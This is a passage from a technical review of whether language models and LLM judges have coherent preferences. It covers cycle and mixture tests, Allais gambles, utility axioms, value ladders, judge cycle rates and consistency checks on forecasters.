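Satisfying the triangle inequality does not prove that choices among seven items come from a mixture of rankings, so a linear program was used to search for weights on the rankings that fit the data.

| Model | Weak ordering | Decisive ordering | Mixture |
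|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

All 13 sets that fitted a mixture of rankings also fitted a weak ordering. The other 24 sets contained cycles, and no mixture could explain any of these sets. So none of the 60 sets resembled the academic's choices, where the majorities form a cycle but a mixture explains the choices.

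The mixture test can be too strict. If a model chooses A over B and B over C 99% of the time, but A over C only 95% of the time, it fails because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 = 1.03, which exceeds 1. Few people would call that model incoherent. Some of the sets with a decisive ordering also failed the mixture test. Wasson and colleagues report only whether each set passed, not how close it came, and they do not state the numerical tolerance they used.

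The test can also be too lenient. If every probability lies between one-third and two-thirds, the triangle inequality cannot fail, because the left-hand side is at most 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) used a similar method to Wasson and colleagues and found a much higher pass rate. It gave 20 open-weight models sets of five gambles, in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. On average, a model's choices fitted a mixture for 25 of its 30 sets at the lowest temperature and 28 at the highest. Song and colleagues attribute the increase to the fact that raising the temperature moves every probability towards 50%, not to greater coherence.

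Song and colleagues' results also point to a consistent decision rule as a cause of cycles, separate from noise or a mixture. A chooser who takes the bigger prize when the chances of winning are similar, and the better chance when they are far apart, can produce the same cycle every time, as can a judge that decides only close calls by length. Of the 330 cyclic triples they found, 222 ran in the direction that the chooser's rule predicts and 108 in the opposite direction. Five models leaned the other way, though, and Qwen 3 30B alone supplied 54 of the 222.

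### How averaging creates order

Passing a test of transitivity does not show that a model is responding to the content of the choices. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the vignettes, the model's ranking, or the list of its violations, changed in 26 of 30 cases. Grok's one decisive ordering passed all three tests, but its ranking was almost exactly the reverse of the one Grok gave when the same vignettes appeared in the opposite order. The preferred act changed in 20 of the 21 pairs, so Grok was choosing mainly by position.

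Researchers usually deal with position effects by averaging over both orders. Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets and repeated the tests. Four of the five models then passed both the weak ordering and mixture tests, and all four ranked violations of physical care as worst and disloyalty as least bad. Gemini passed the mixture test on the averaged probabilities even though it had failed on every individual set.

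Averaging choices across the two presentation orders can make a model pass the mixture test even if it has no underlying ranking. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 90% of the time, and reverses all three preferences when the vignettes swap positions. Each set of choices fails the test, but their average is 50% on every pair, which passes.

The mixture test is biased in this direction. If two sets of choices each come from a mixture of rankings, so does their average, because combining two mixtures gives another mixture. Averaging can therefore turn a fail into a pass, but not the reverse. However, averaging can break a weak ordering. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and A over C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set has a ranking, but the averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45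 form a cycle.

The averaged rankings for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok match none of their individual rankings. Wasson and colleagues write that this is true of every model, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking of the fourth group of vignettes, in both orders. GPT-5.2 was also the most stable model, producing the same ranking or violations in both orders for three of its six groups. For a model like this, the average may summarise a real tendency.

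### How far the two studies conflict

Chawla and colleagues reject "random utility models", by which they mean models that give each item one fixed score plus independent noise, and propose a mixture of rankings instead. Wasson and colleagues find that "general random utility" usually fails, but they use the term to mean any distribution over rankings.

The broader definition includes the narrower one. It also includes every version of the mixture Bradley–Terry model, because the Bradley–Terry formula and a coin flip are each equivalent to drawing a ranking at random. The 47 sets that failed the mixture test therefore cannot come from a single score with independent noise. They also cannot come exactly from the model that Chawla and colleagues propose, however many components it has.

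The studies thus agree that a single score with independent noise is often inadequate, and disagree about whether several rankings are the right replacement. They used different evidence to reach their answers:

| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Jokes, moral dilemmas, two factual tasks | Moral violations |
| Items compared | 50 per task | 7 per set |
| Models | Seven, with 7–35 billion parameters | Five widely used models, including GPT-5.2 |
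| Reasoning | Allowed in reasoning models | Turned off |
| Source of probabilities | Repeated answers | Next-token probabilities |
| Evidence on mixtures | Better prediction of hidden choices | Exact fit to each set |

A mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking and still fail an exact test, so both results could be right even for the same model. Reasoning might also matter, because a model that reasons before answering may focus on fairness in one sample and on years of life lost in another, and so follow different rankings. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities before the model could reason, and they leave open whether reasoning would change their results.

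Small changes in how researchers ask the questions can greatly change the results. When Song and colleagues showed 12 models a record of their ten most recent choices, the average number of sets that fitted a mixture fell from 26 to 17 out of 30, and the number with a weak ordering fell from 23 to 11.

The averaging result is a bigger problem for Chawla and colleagues. They controlled for wording and order when testing for a single score, but fitted the mixture to choices pooled across all eight conditions, so some of their components might reflect different prompts instead of different rankings within one prompt. A more direct test would check the triangle inequality on their win rates for one wording and order at a time, allowing for sampling error. Failures would be evidence against any mixture of rankings, while cyclic majorities that passed would be the pattern Wasson and colleagues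 never found.

Neither study tested models on comparing AI responses, although choosing the funnier joke comes close. Their results still matter for methods that remove cycles because they assume cycles are random error. A developer can test that assumption on a particular judge by repeating the same prompt many times. If the majority choices still form a cycle, more samples will not remove it. Averaging over wordings and option orders might, but the developer should check each condition separately first, because the averaged preferences can be transitive even when the preferences in every condition are not.

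## Tests of independence and of stated amounts

A judge whose preferences contain no cycles can still choose inconsistently between gambles, or assign contradictory numbers to its preferences. Both problems matter because training depends on the size of rewards as well as their order.

### Allais's gambles

Allais's gambles show why many people's choices violate independence, the rule that mixing two gambles with the same third one never reverses a preference. *On rereading Savage* (2021) uses prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000, which we can assign to 100 equally likely lottery tickets:

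| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| II | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| III | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| IV | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people take the certain $500,000 when offered I or II, but many of the same people take IV over III because its prize is much larger and its chance of winning is only slightly lower.

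Tickets 12–100 pay the same under I as under II, and the same under III as under IV. On the other eleven tickets, I is the same as III, and II is the same as IV. Both choices therefore depend on whether $500,000 for certain is better than a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000. Independence permits choosing I and III, or II and IV, but not I and IV.

The same conflict appears in expected utilities. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $2,500,000 a utility of 1, and $500,000 a utility of x. Choosing I over II requires x > 0.10 + 0.89x, so x must be above 10/11 (about 0.91). Choosing IV over III requires 0.10 > 0.11x, so x must be below 10/11. Risk aversion can't explain both choices, since it only makes x larger.

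Whether the usual choices are a mistake depends partly on what counts as an outcome. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that these choices violate independence if people care only about what they receive, but not if they also care about what they would have received otherwise. Someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing II gave up a certain $500,000, which may feel worse than losing a gamble that was likely to lose.

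### Why expected reward satisfies independence

*A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (2019) explains that independence requires preferences to be linear in the probabilities. Expected reward is linear by definition. If r(A), r(B) and r(C) are the rewards of three responses, a gamble between A and C is worth

R(pA + (1−p)C) = p·r(A) + (1−p)·r(C)

Replacing A with B changes this value by p(r(B) − r(A)). The sign of the change doesn't depend on C or p, so mixing in C can never reverse the preference. This holds for any rewards, even random ones, so testing whether expected reward satisfies independence is as uninformative as searching a scalar model's rankings for cycles.

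RLHF values language models in this way, because a language model that samples its responses is in effect a gamble over responses. The full training objective also includes a nonlinear penalty for straying from a reference model. Suppose the reference model produces A and B equally often, A has a reward of 0.1, B has a reward of 0, and the penalty has a weight of 1. Always producing A scores 0.1 − 0.69 = −0.59, and always producing B scores −0.69, so A is better. If each policy is then mixed half and half with "always A", the first is unchanged, but the second becomes an even split between A and B, which matches the reference model and scores 0.05. The preference has reversed even though the rewards are the same.

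Independence is a real test only when a model scores a written description of a gamble, such as "a 50% chance of $100", as it would any other text.

### Testing four axioms at once

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The models included Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, some tested both with and without reasoning. Models answered "A", "B" or "Indifferent", and the score for each axiom was the proportion of tests passed.

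- Completeness: the model saw the same two options in both orders, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It failed if its choice changed with the order or it declined to compare them.
- Transitivity: the model compared all three pairs in a triple. One triple consisted of a lie that saves a life, a truth that results in a death, and a silence that results in a death.
- Continuity: the model chose between $20 for certain and a gamble between $30 and $10, as the chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. It passed if it switched only once.
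- Independence: the model compared two gambles, then compared them again after the researchers had mixed each with a third. It failed if its preference reversed.

Models that reasoned before answering complied more often than those that did not, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models that do not reason first often fail even basic requirements of rationality. They also steered models towards emotions such as fear and anger, by telling them to pretend to feel the emotion or by altering their internal activations. Both methods lowered compliance modestly, and stronger steering lowered it more.

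Some of these tests measure something other than the axiom they are named after. The completeness test mostly tests for position bias. The continuity test checks that a better chance of the larger prize never makes the gamble less attractive. A model that took the gamble only when $30 was certain would pass this test but violate continuity.

The continuity and independence prompts also included the instruction "Your goal should be to maximize your monetary gain". Tak and colleagues added it because these tests need options with a known order. But the instruction gives each question a correct answer, so a failure may show only that the model misread the instruction or miscalculated. One sample question offers a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, and both options pay $10 otherwise. The first is better for anyone who prefers more money. Allais's gambles are a harder test because they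 offer a choice between a certain prize and a chance of a larger one, with no instruction about how to weigh the two.

Without that instruction, the reasoning models still tended to maximize expected winnings. Qwen3 4B switched sharply from the certain sum to the gamble once the gamble had the higher expected value. A model that always maximized expected winnings would choose II, worth $695,000 on average, over a certain $500,000, and would also choose IV over III. It would satisfy independence but give poor advice to the many people who prefer the certain sum.

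### Adding an irrelevant option

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, for independence of irrelevant alternatives. Each model chose between two investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, then chose again among those two and a third with a lower return and more risk than either. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

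The score for each comparison is 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log-odds of choosing the first portfolio over the second. A score of 1 means the third portfolio did not change the odds, and a score of 0.5 means the odds tripled or fell by two-thirds.

| Condition | Lowest average score | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity (prefers higher return with lower risk) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
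| Continuity | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Completeness (answers with a valid letter) | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 0.122 | 0.920 |
| Reflexivity (treats identical portfolios equally) | 0.000 | 0.836 |

The paper calls independence of irrelevant alternatives the weakest of the six conditions, but 11 of the 12 models scored lower on reflexivity. When the two portfolios were identical, most models overwhelmingly favoured one position. The paper discounts this result because the investor receives the same portfolio either way. For the other choice tests, the researchers corrected for position bias by swapping the options.

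The scores for irrelevant alternatives are hard to compare between models, because the formula gives lower scores to models with stronger preferences. A model that always chose at random would score 1. If one model's log-odds respond ten times as strongly as another's to every difference in value, the same disturbance in value produces a D ten times as large. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest score and Llama 3.1 8B the highest, and Gemma's log-odds responded about 38 times as strongly as Llama's to differences in value.

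A change in the odds also doesn't always change the choice. The paper finds that the order of the models' preferences was fairly stable but their intensity was not, so the third option affected the choice only when the other two were close. A developer who uses a judge only to pick the best response could tolerate this instability more easily than one who trains on the judge's probabilities.

### When stated amounts disagree

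Language models can also rate how much better one option is than another. These amounts can be inconsistent with each other even if the ranking they imply is transitive.

Suppose three flights, A, B and C, cost $300 each, and a model estimates how much extra a traveller would pay for one over another. Its estimates are $50 for A over B, $30 for B over C, and $20 for A over C. These rank the flights A, B, C, with no cycle. But the first two imply that A is worth $80 more than C, four times the model's direct estimate.

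*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for contradictions of this kind. Each model read a description of a user's preferences and answered two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. The other gave two items with their prices and asked how much to add to or subtract from the second price to make the user indifferent between them.

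The hypothesis under test is that each item x has a single dollar value U(x), and that an item offered at price p is worth U(x) − p to the user. The model's average answers should then satisfy two conditions:

- Path sums: the answer for A and C should equal the sum of the answers for A and B and for B and C.
- Direct and separate valuations: the answer for two items should equal the difference between their separate values, after subtracting their prices.

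Ford and colleagues also found the values of U that best fit all the answers and measured the typical remaining error. In the flight example, the best fit puts A $30 above B and B $10 above C, which leaves each of the three answers off by $20. The separate valuations could add another inconsistency. If the model estimated that the traveller would pay up to $350 for A and $360 for B, those valuations would rank B first, while its other answers rank A first.

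They asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, to partly average out random variation. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the items' prices, then the percentage of comparisons that failed each test at the 5% level.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Failed path sums | Failed direct vs separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 19.9 | 68.8 | 85.4 |
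| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1 | 2.0 | 18.9 | 53.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 19.2 | 38.5 | 83.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0 | 3.2 | 23.2 | 39.6 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9 | 6.1 | 36.0 | 55.2 | 87.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0 | 2.8 | 44.9 | 6.2 | 41.7 |

The errors for flights and apartments were statistically clear but mostly small, at $8 to $18 for a flight. For hotels they ranged from $104 to $247. Ford and colleagues caution against comparing the three categories, because the sets of questions had different structures. Every model failed the direct-versus-separate test more often than the path-sum test. In 2–13% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two valuation methods clearly favoured different items.

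Qwen failed the fewest comparisons of the six models, so it would look the most consistent by failure rate alone, but it had the largest error on hotels. A comparison fails only if the discrepancy is too large to be due to chance, so a model whose answers vary widely can pass even with large discrepancies.

If the user's preferences fit a single dollar value for each item, a failed test proves that at least one of the model's answers is inaccurate but, as with a cycle, does not show which one. The preferences might not fit, though, because subtracting the price from the value assumes that an extra $100 always matters equally. That is more plausible for a flight than for rent that takes up much of someone's income. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people also give inconsistent valuations when the framing changes.

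Tak and colleagues found a simpler contradiction in the prices that Qwen3 4B, with reasoning, gave for small items such as a mug or an umbrella. On average, it would pay up to $7.89 for an item but sell the same item for as little as $5.17. A trader could sell the model an item and buy it back for up to $2.72 less. People usually err in the opposite direction, demanding more to give up an item than they would pay to get it, which protects them from this trade.

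### Do utilities become more coherent with scale?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about language models' preferences. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They combined the answers from both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ²:

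P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the role of the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. The fitted utilities had lower error for more capable models, with a correlation of −0.77 between that error and a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The chance of a cycle in a random triple fell below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues also report that the models closely followed the expected utility property, under which the utility of a gamble equals the average utility of its outcomes. This property is stricter than independence because it requires the numbers to match, not only the order.

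Cycles may have fallen partly because larger models are more decisive, rather than because their preferences are better ordered. With one sample per pair, a model that follows a perfect ranking 60% of the time produces cycles in 24% of triples, while one that follows it 99% of the time produces them in only 1%. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive, so their cycle rates would have been lower even if their underlying rankings were no more coherent than those of smaller models.

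Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They tested whether preferences respond sensibly when an outcome gets better or worse. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to turn outcomes from the same list into "value ladders", each containing the original outcome, three worse versions and three better ones. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders. Each model compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A ladder passed against a given outcome if the win rate never fell from one version to the next better one.

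On average, only 59.5% of these sequences passed. The pass rate ranged from 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 without instruction training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models nonetheless understood the ladders, since they chose the better of two versions of the same outcome 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
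|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped most of these models, as Tak and colleagues also found, but it made GLM-4.5 worse. Size had no consistent effect in the GPT-5.4 family, where the middle model was the most coherent with or without reasoning. Three models from one developer are too few to overturn a trend across 23, but they show that a larger model is not always more coherent.

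The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because a model can have few cycles and still fail many ladders. A ladder has six steps, and it fails if the win rate falls at any of them. If steps failed independently, a ladder pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of steps passed. Most falls also need not involve a cycle. For example, a model might nearly always prefer the better version in a direct comparison, but prefer the better version to an unrelated outcome 80% of the time and the worse version to the same outcome 90% of the time. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity but still fit a ranking.

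A model can also pass the ladder test by ignoring the differences between versions of an outcome. If it prefers every version to a given alternative, its win rate is flat at 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat win rates, and only 58% of its sequences with reasoning showed a statistically significant trend. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning passed least often of the instruction-trained models, but 86% of its sequences had a significant trend. Its preferences responded to the improvements more reliably than Claude's, though less smoothly.

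### From stated preferences to behaviour

A utility function that predicts new choices well may still reveal little about what a model does outside that choice format. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices in four areas, including countries and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area.

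The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three language-model judges, who saw neither the outcome nor the model's ranking, compared the work. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of decided comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7–53.6%). Working for a preferred outcome did not clearly improve quality in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

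Telling the models directly that the competition was important and that they must perform well improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the work that followed this instruction won 76.8% of comparisons. This shows that the models could have done better work and that the judges could have noticed. Models also produced worse work when the sponsor would fund something generically harmful. Most likely, the fitted utilities describe how models answer questions about preferences and do not act as general goals. This may not matter to a developer who only needs a judge to compare responses, but preferences measured in one format may not hold in another.

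### Which tests a reward model can fail

These studies all tested language models making choices or valuations, not reward models scoring AI responses. A developer could adapt most of the tests, but a scalar reward model will always pass some of them because of its design.

| Test | Scalar reward model | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Allais's gambles | Can fail | Can fail |
| Utility of a gamble equals the average of its outcomes | Can fail | Can fail, using ratings or fitted utilities |
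| Adding an irrelevant option | Can fail only if the prompt lists the options | Can fail |
| Path sums | Reward differences always pass, but implied prices can fail | Can fail |
| Direct and separate valuations | Has no direct comparisons to test | Can fail |
| Value ladders | Can fail only by misordering the ladder itself | Can fail |

To use Allais's gambles, a tester could write two prompts in which the same user asks which of two gambles to take, and have the reward model score a response recommending each gamble. If the model gives the higher score to I in the first prompt and to IV in the second, no utility function for money explains its scores. This pattern may not be an error, because a reward model learns to predict people's choices and many people choose I and IV. The test finds errors only if the developer wants advice that maximizes expected utility.

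Comparing a gamble's score with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores would show whether rewards behave like von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. We have little reason to expect this of a model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, because the differences between its rewards reflect how often labellers agree. If a model failed the test, that would be a reason for caution about averaging its rewards in training, even if it ranked everything correctly.

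Reward differences on a single prompt always add up, so a path-sum test would have to use implied prices. A tester could vary the price in one recommendation until it scored the same as another, then use the price change as the implied difference in dollars. If these differences did not add up, the model's sensitivity to price would depend on the item or the price level. For a judge, the test of direct and separate valuations is more useful, because developers already use both ratings and pairwise verdicts. A conflict between the two would show that the choice of format affects which responses get rewarded.

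Value ladders are the most promising of these tests for a scalar model. A tester could add factual errors to a response one at a time, or remove steps from a correct proof, and check that the reward falls each time. A scalar model that orders these versions correctly will also rank them consistently against any other response to that prompt. If the model gets the order wrong, the tester can tell which response it scored wrongly, because the correct order is known. That known order is a small amount of ground truth, but with it the test can catch a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, that a search for cycles would miss.

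## Studies that compare consistency with accuracy

Most consistency checks, unlike value ladders, do not use a known correct order, so their usefulness depends on how closely consistency tracks accuracy. Researchers have measured this relationship on labeled tasks.

Consistency checks could help a developer rank judges if judges with fewer violations are right more often. They could also help locate errors if the judgments involved in a violation are wrong more often than other judgments. A check can do one without the other. For example, if every judge had the same cycle rate, a developer could not use cycles to rank the judges but might still use them to find each judge's mistakes.

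### Checks without ground truth

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave these checks a general form. They wanted to test models that outperform people and whose answers people cannot grade. The tester looks for a relation P between questions that guarantees a relation Q between their correct answers. If P holds for the questions and the model's answers break Q, at least one answer is wrong. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the model says 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the tester cannot tell which from the numbers alone.

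Transitivity is a check of this kind only where the responses have a true ranking.

Fluri and colleagues applied the idea to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any person. The engine rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns should not change its rating, and neither should playing the only legal move. In 200,000 positions without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because White could force checkmate. The earlier rating was the wrong one, but recognizing that requires knowledge of chess.

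Consistency distinguished stronger versions of the engine from weaker ones. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions, which makes it stronger, cut the number of consistency failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The failure rate also depended on how the tester looked for failures. A search algorithm designed to find inconsistencies found up to nine times more of them than random sampling did.

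Fluri and colleagues found simpler failures in language models. GPT-3.5-Turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record.

### Cycle rates and accuracy in language-model judges

Liu and colleagues proposed the Cycle Incidence Rate to measure a judge's stability without labels. The judge compares every pair in a set of responses to the same prompt, and the rate is the percentage of sets that contain at least one cycle of any length. Ties cannot be part of a cycle. The rate rises with the number of responses, so Liu and colleagues always used sets of four. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair, without ties, would score 62.5%.

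They measured the rate on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three worse ones. It ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Accuracy on the same benchmark is the share of comparisons between the correct response and a worse one that the judge gets right. It covers only three of the six possible pairs for each prompt, so a judge could have perfect accuracy and still produce cycles among the three worse responses.

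Liu and colleagues also varied the prompt given to one judge, Qwen3-32B:

| Prompt | Instruction about ties | Cycle Incidence Rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | Prefer a clear winner | 6.7% | 85.7% |
| P5 | Prefer a clear winner | 6.3% | 84.2% |
| P3 | Prefer a clear winner | 5.7% | 82.0% |
| P4 | Declare a tie if in doubt | 2.3% | 76.8% |

The most accurate prompt had the most cycles, and a developer who chose the prompt with the fewest cycles would have chosen the least accurate one.

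Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to ties. A judge that declares more ties picks fewer winners, which leaves fewer ways to form a cycle. The best evidence for this is the comparison between P3 and P4, which list the same criteria in the same order and differ mainly in their instructions for cases where the judge is unsure.

Whether caution also lowers accuracy depends on how the tester scores ties. Suppose a judge gets 80 comparisons right and 20 wrong. A new prompt lets it declare ties, and it does so on the 15 hardest comparisons, 8 of which it had been getting right. It now has 72 right, 13 wrong and 15 ties. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 72% if ties count as errors, but rises to 85% if the tester leaves them out. Liu and colleagues leave ties out in a figure caption, but the algorithm they list counts them as errors. If they used the algorithm, the link between cycles and accuracy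 comes partly from the scoring.

Four prompts are also very few. Their cycle rates and accuracies have a correlation of 0.98, but even if the two measures were unrelated, four prompts would fall in the same order on both one time in 24. Liu and colleagues chose the prompts because they performed differently on this benchmark, not at random. Apart from P4, the cycle rates differ by only one percentage point, and a rate of 6% measured on 1,000 sets would have a standard error of about 0.75 points. The data refute the idea that fewer cycles always mean higher accuracy, but they do not establish the reverse. They also fit poorly with the paper's description of accuracy and stability as "orthogonal", which would imply no correlation.

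Wang and colleagues found that fewer ties went with fewer violations. Their method, TrustJudge, turns many ties into verdicts. It reduced the share of inconsistent sets of five by 10.8 to 36.9 percentage points, while accuracy stayed the same or improved. Their consistency measure, unlike the Cycle Incidence Rate, counts violations that involve ties, and their accuracy measure counts a tie as an error. Replacing ties with verdicts can therefore improve both. A correlation between consistency and accuracy means little unless we know how the tester counted ties in each.

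In the audit of long-form answers by Jahan and colleagues, all three judges had almost the same accuracy, even though the judge with the most cycles had about three times as many as the judge with the fewest.

### Finding the wrong judgment in a cycle

Liu and colleagues argue that cycles show which judgments are wrong, and they build a training method on that idea. They tested the claim only in simulations, with 8 to 12 responses, a true ranking and independent errors. An algorithm arranged the responses in the order that best fitted the judgments, then flagged the judgments that conflicted with this order. On average, 85% of the flagged judgments were wrong, compared with 20% of all judgments. The share of flagged judgments that were wrong was 76% with 8 responses and 92% with 12.

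The Cycle Incidence Rate uses sets of four responses, which give the algorithm much less information. If a judge gets each pair right 90% of the time, independently, it will produce a cycle in 25% of sets. In 58% of those sets, only one triple is cyclic, and its three judgments each have the same 37% chance of being wrong. In the other 42%, two cyclic triples share one comparison, which is wrong 78% of the time. Discarding the judgment most likely to be wrong would remove a real error in just over half of the sets with cycles.

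The labels in RewardBench 2 support a firmer conclusion that does not depend on errors being independent. Suppose the judge prefers the correct response to X, X to Y, and Y to the correct response. The first judgment must be right and the last must be wrong. So in any cyclic triple that includes the correct response, exactly half of the labelled judgments are wrong, compared with 14% of all labelled judgments under prompt P2.

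Most errors do not produce a cycle, though. Under P2, 100 sets contain 300 labelled comparisons and about 43 errors, counting ties. About 7 of the 100 sets contain a cycle. Those sets would account for about 20 of the 43 errors if the judge got all three labelled comparisons wrong in each, and 7 if it got one wrong in each. A developer who sent every set with a cycle to a human reviewer would therefore miss more than half of the errors, and probably a large majority.

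*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* tested on real data whether removing cycles improves a ranking. Three human annotators had scored the summaries for quality. For each of four judges, the paper discarded the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles, ranked the summaries using the rest, and compared the result with the human ranking. It also ranked the summaries by how many comparisons each had won, leaving the cycles in place. Removing cycles gave a ranking closer to the human one than counting wins did for only one of the four judges. The paper attributes this to most documents having few cycles or none, which left little to remove.

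### Forecasts that contradict each other

Forecasting is a better test than preferences because every question eventually gets an answer. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compares consistency with accuracy across language models. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

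They measured inconsistency by how much a trader could be sure of winning from the forecaster, as Andrews's penalty for incoherent probabilities does. The difference is that their trader deals with a market maker that charges logarithmic prices. If the forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 log(√(p(1−q)) + √((1−p)q))

The profit is zero when p + q = 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.01. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they give a profit of 0.057, because an error of a few points matters more for a very likely or very unlikely event. A second measure counts how many standard deviations the forecasts are from those of a consistent forecaster that estimates probabilities by random sampling.

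Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, and ran some of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They applied ten checks to 242 questions from prediction platforms and 1,000 questions generated from news articles. The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's violations and its Brier score, so a positive number means less consistent forecasters were less accurate. Each cell lists the correlation for the profit measure first, then for the sampling measure.

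| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| And: P(A and B) is compatible with P(A) and P(B) | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.54, 0.71 |
| Paraphrase: two wordings get the same probability | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 |
| Or: P(A or B) is compatible with P(A) and P(B) | 0.14, 0.24 | −0.24, −0.31 |
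| All ten checks | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 |

Together, the checks ranked the forecasters by accuracy fairly well. They did better than MMLU error rates, a measure of general ability, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score. But individual checks varied greatly, and on the news questions, forecasters that did better on negation tended to be slightly less accurate. This may be partly because some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. For example, a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks, though it fails the conditional check because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

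Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation supports using these checks to compare a varied group of models, but it is weaker evidence that the checks can distinguish between models of similar ability or versions of one model.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a single model, Qwen3-8B, on about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles. They rewarded correct answers and well-judged probabilities, but not consistency. The model's forecasts became more accurate, and its average violations on the same ten checks fell by 15% on the profit measure and 4% on the sampling measure. These averages come from the paper's appendix and do not match the reductions of 44% and 19% given in the main text.

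Greater accuracy did not make the model more consistent on every check. Violations of the "and" check fell by 75% on the profit measure, but violations of the negation check rose by 46%. A tester who used only the negation check would have concluded that training had made the model worse.

### Whether removing contradictions improves forecasts

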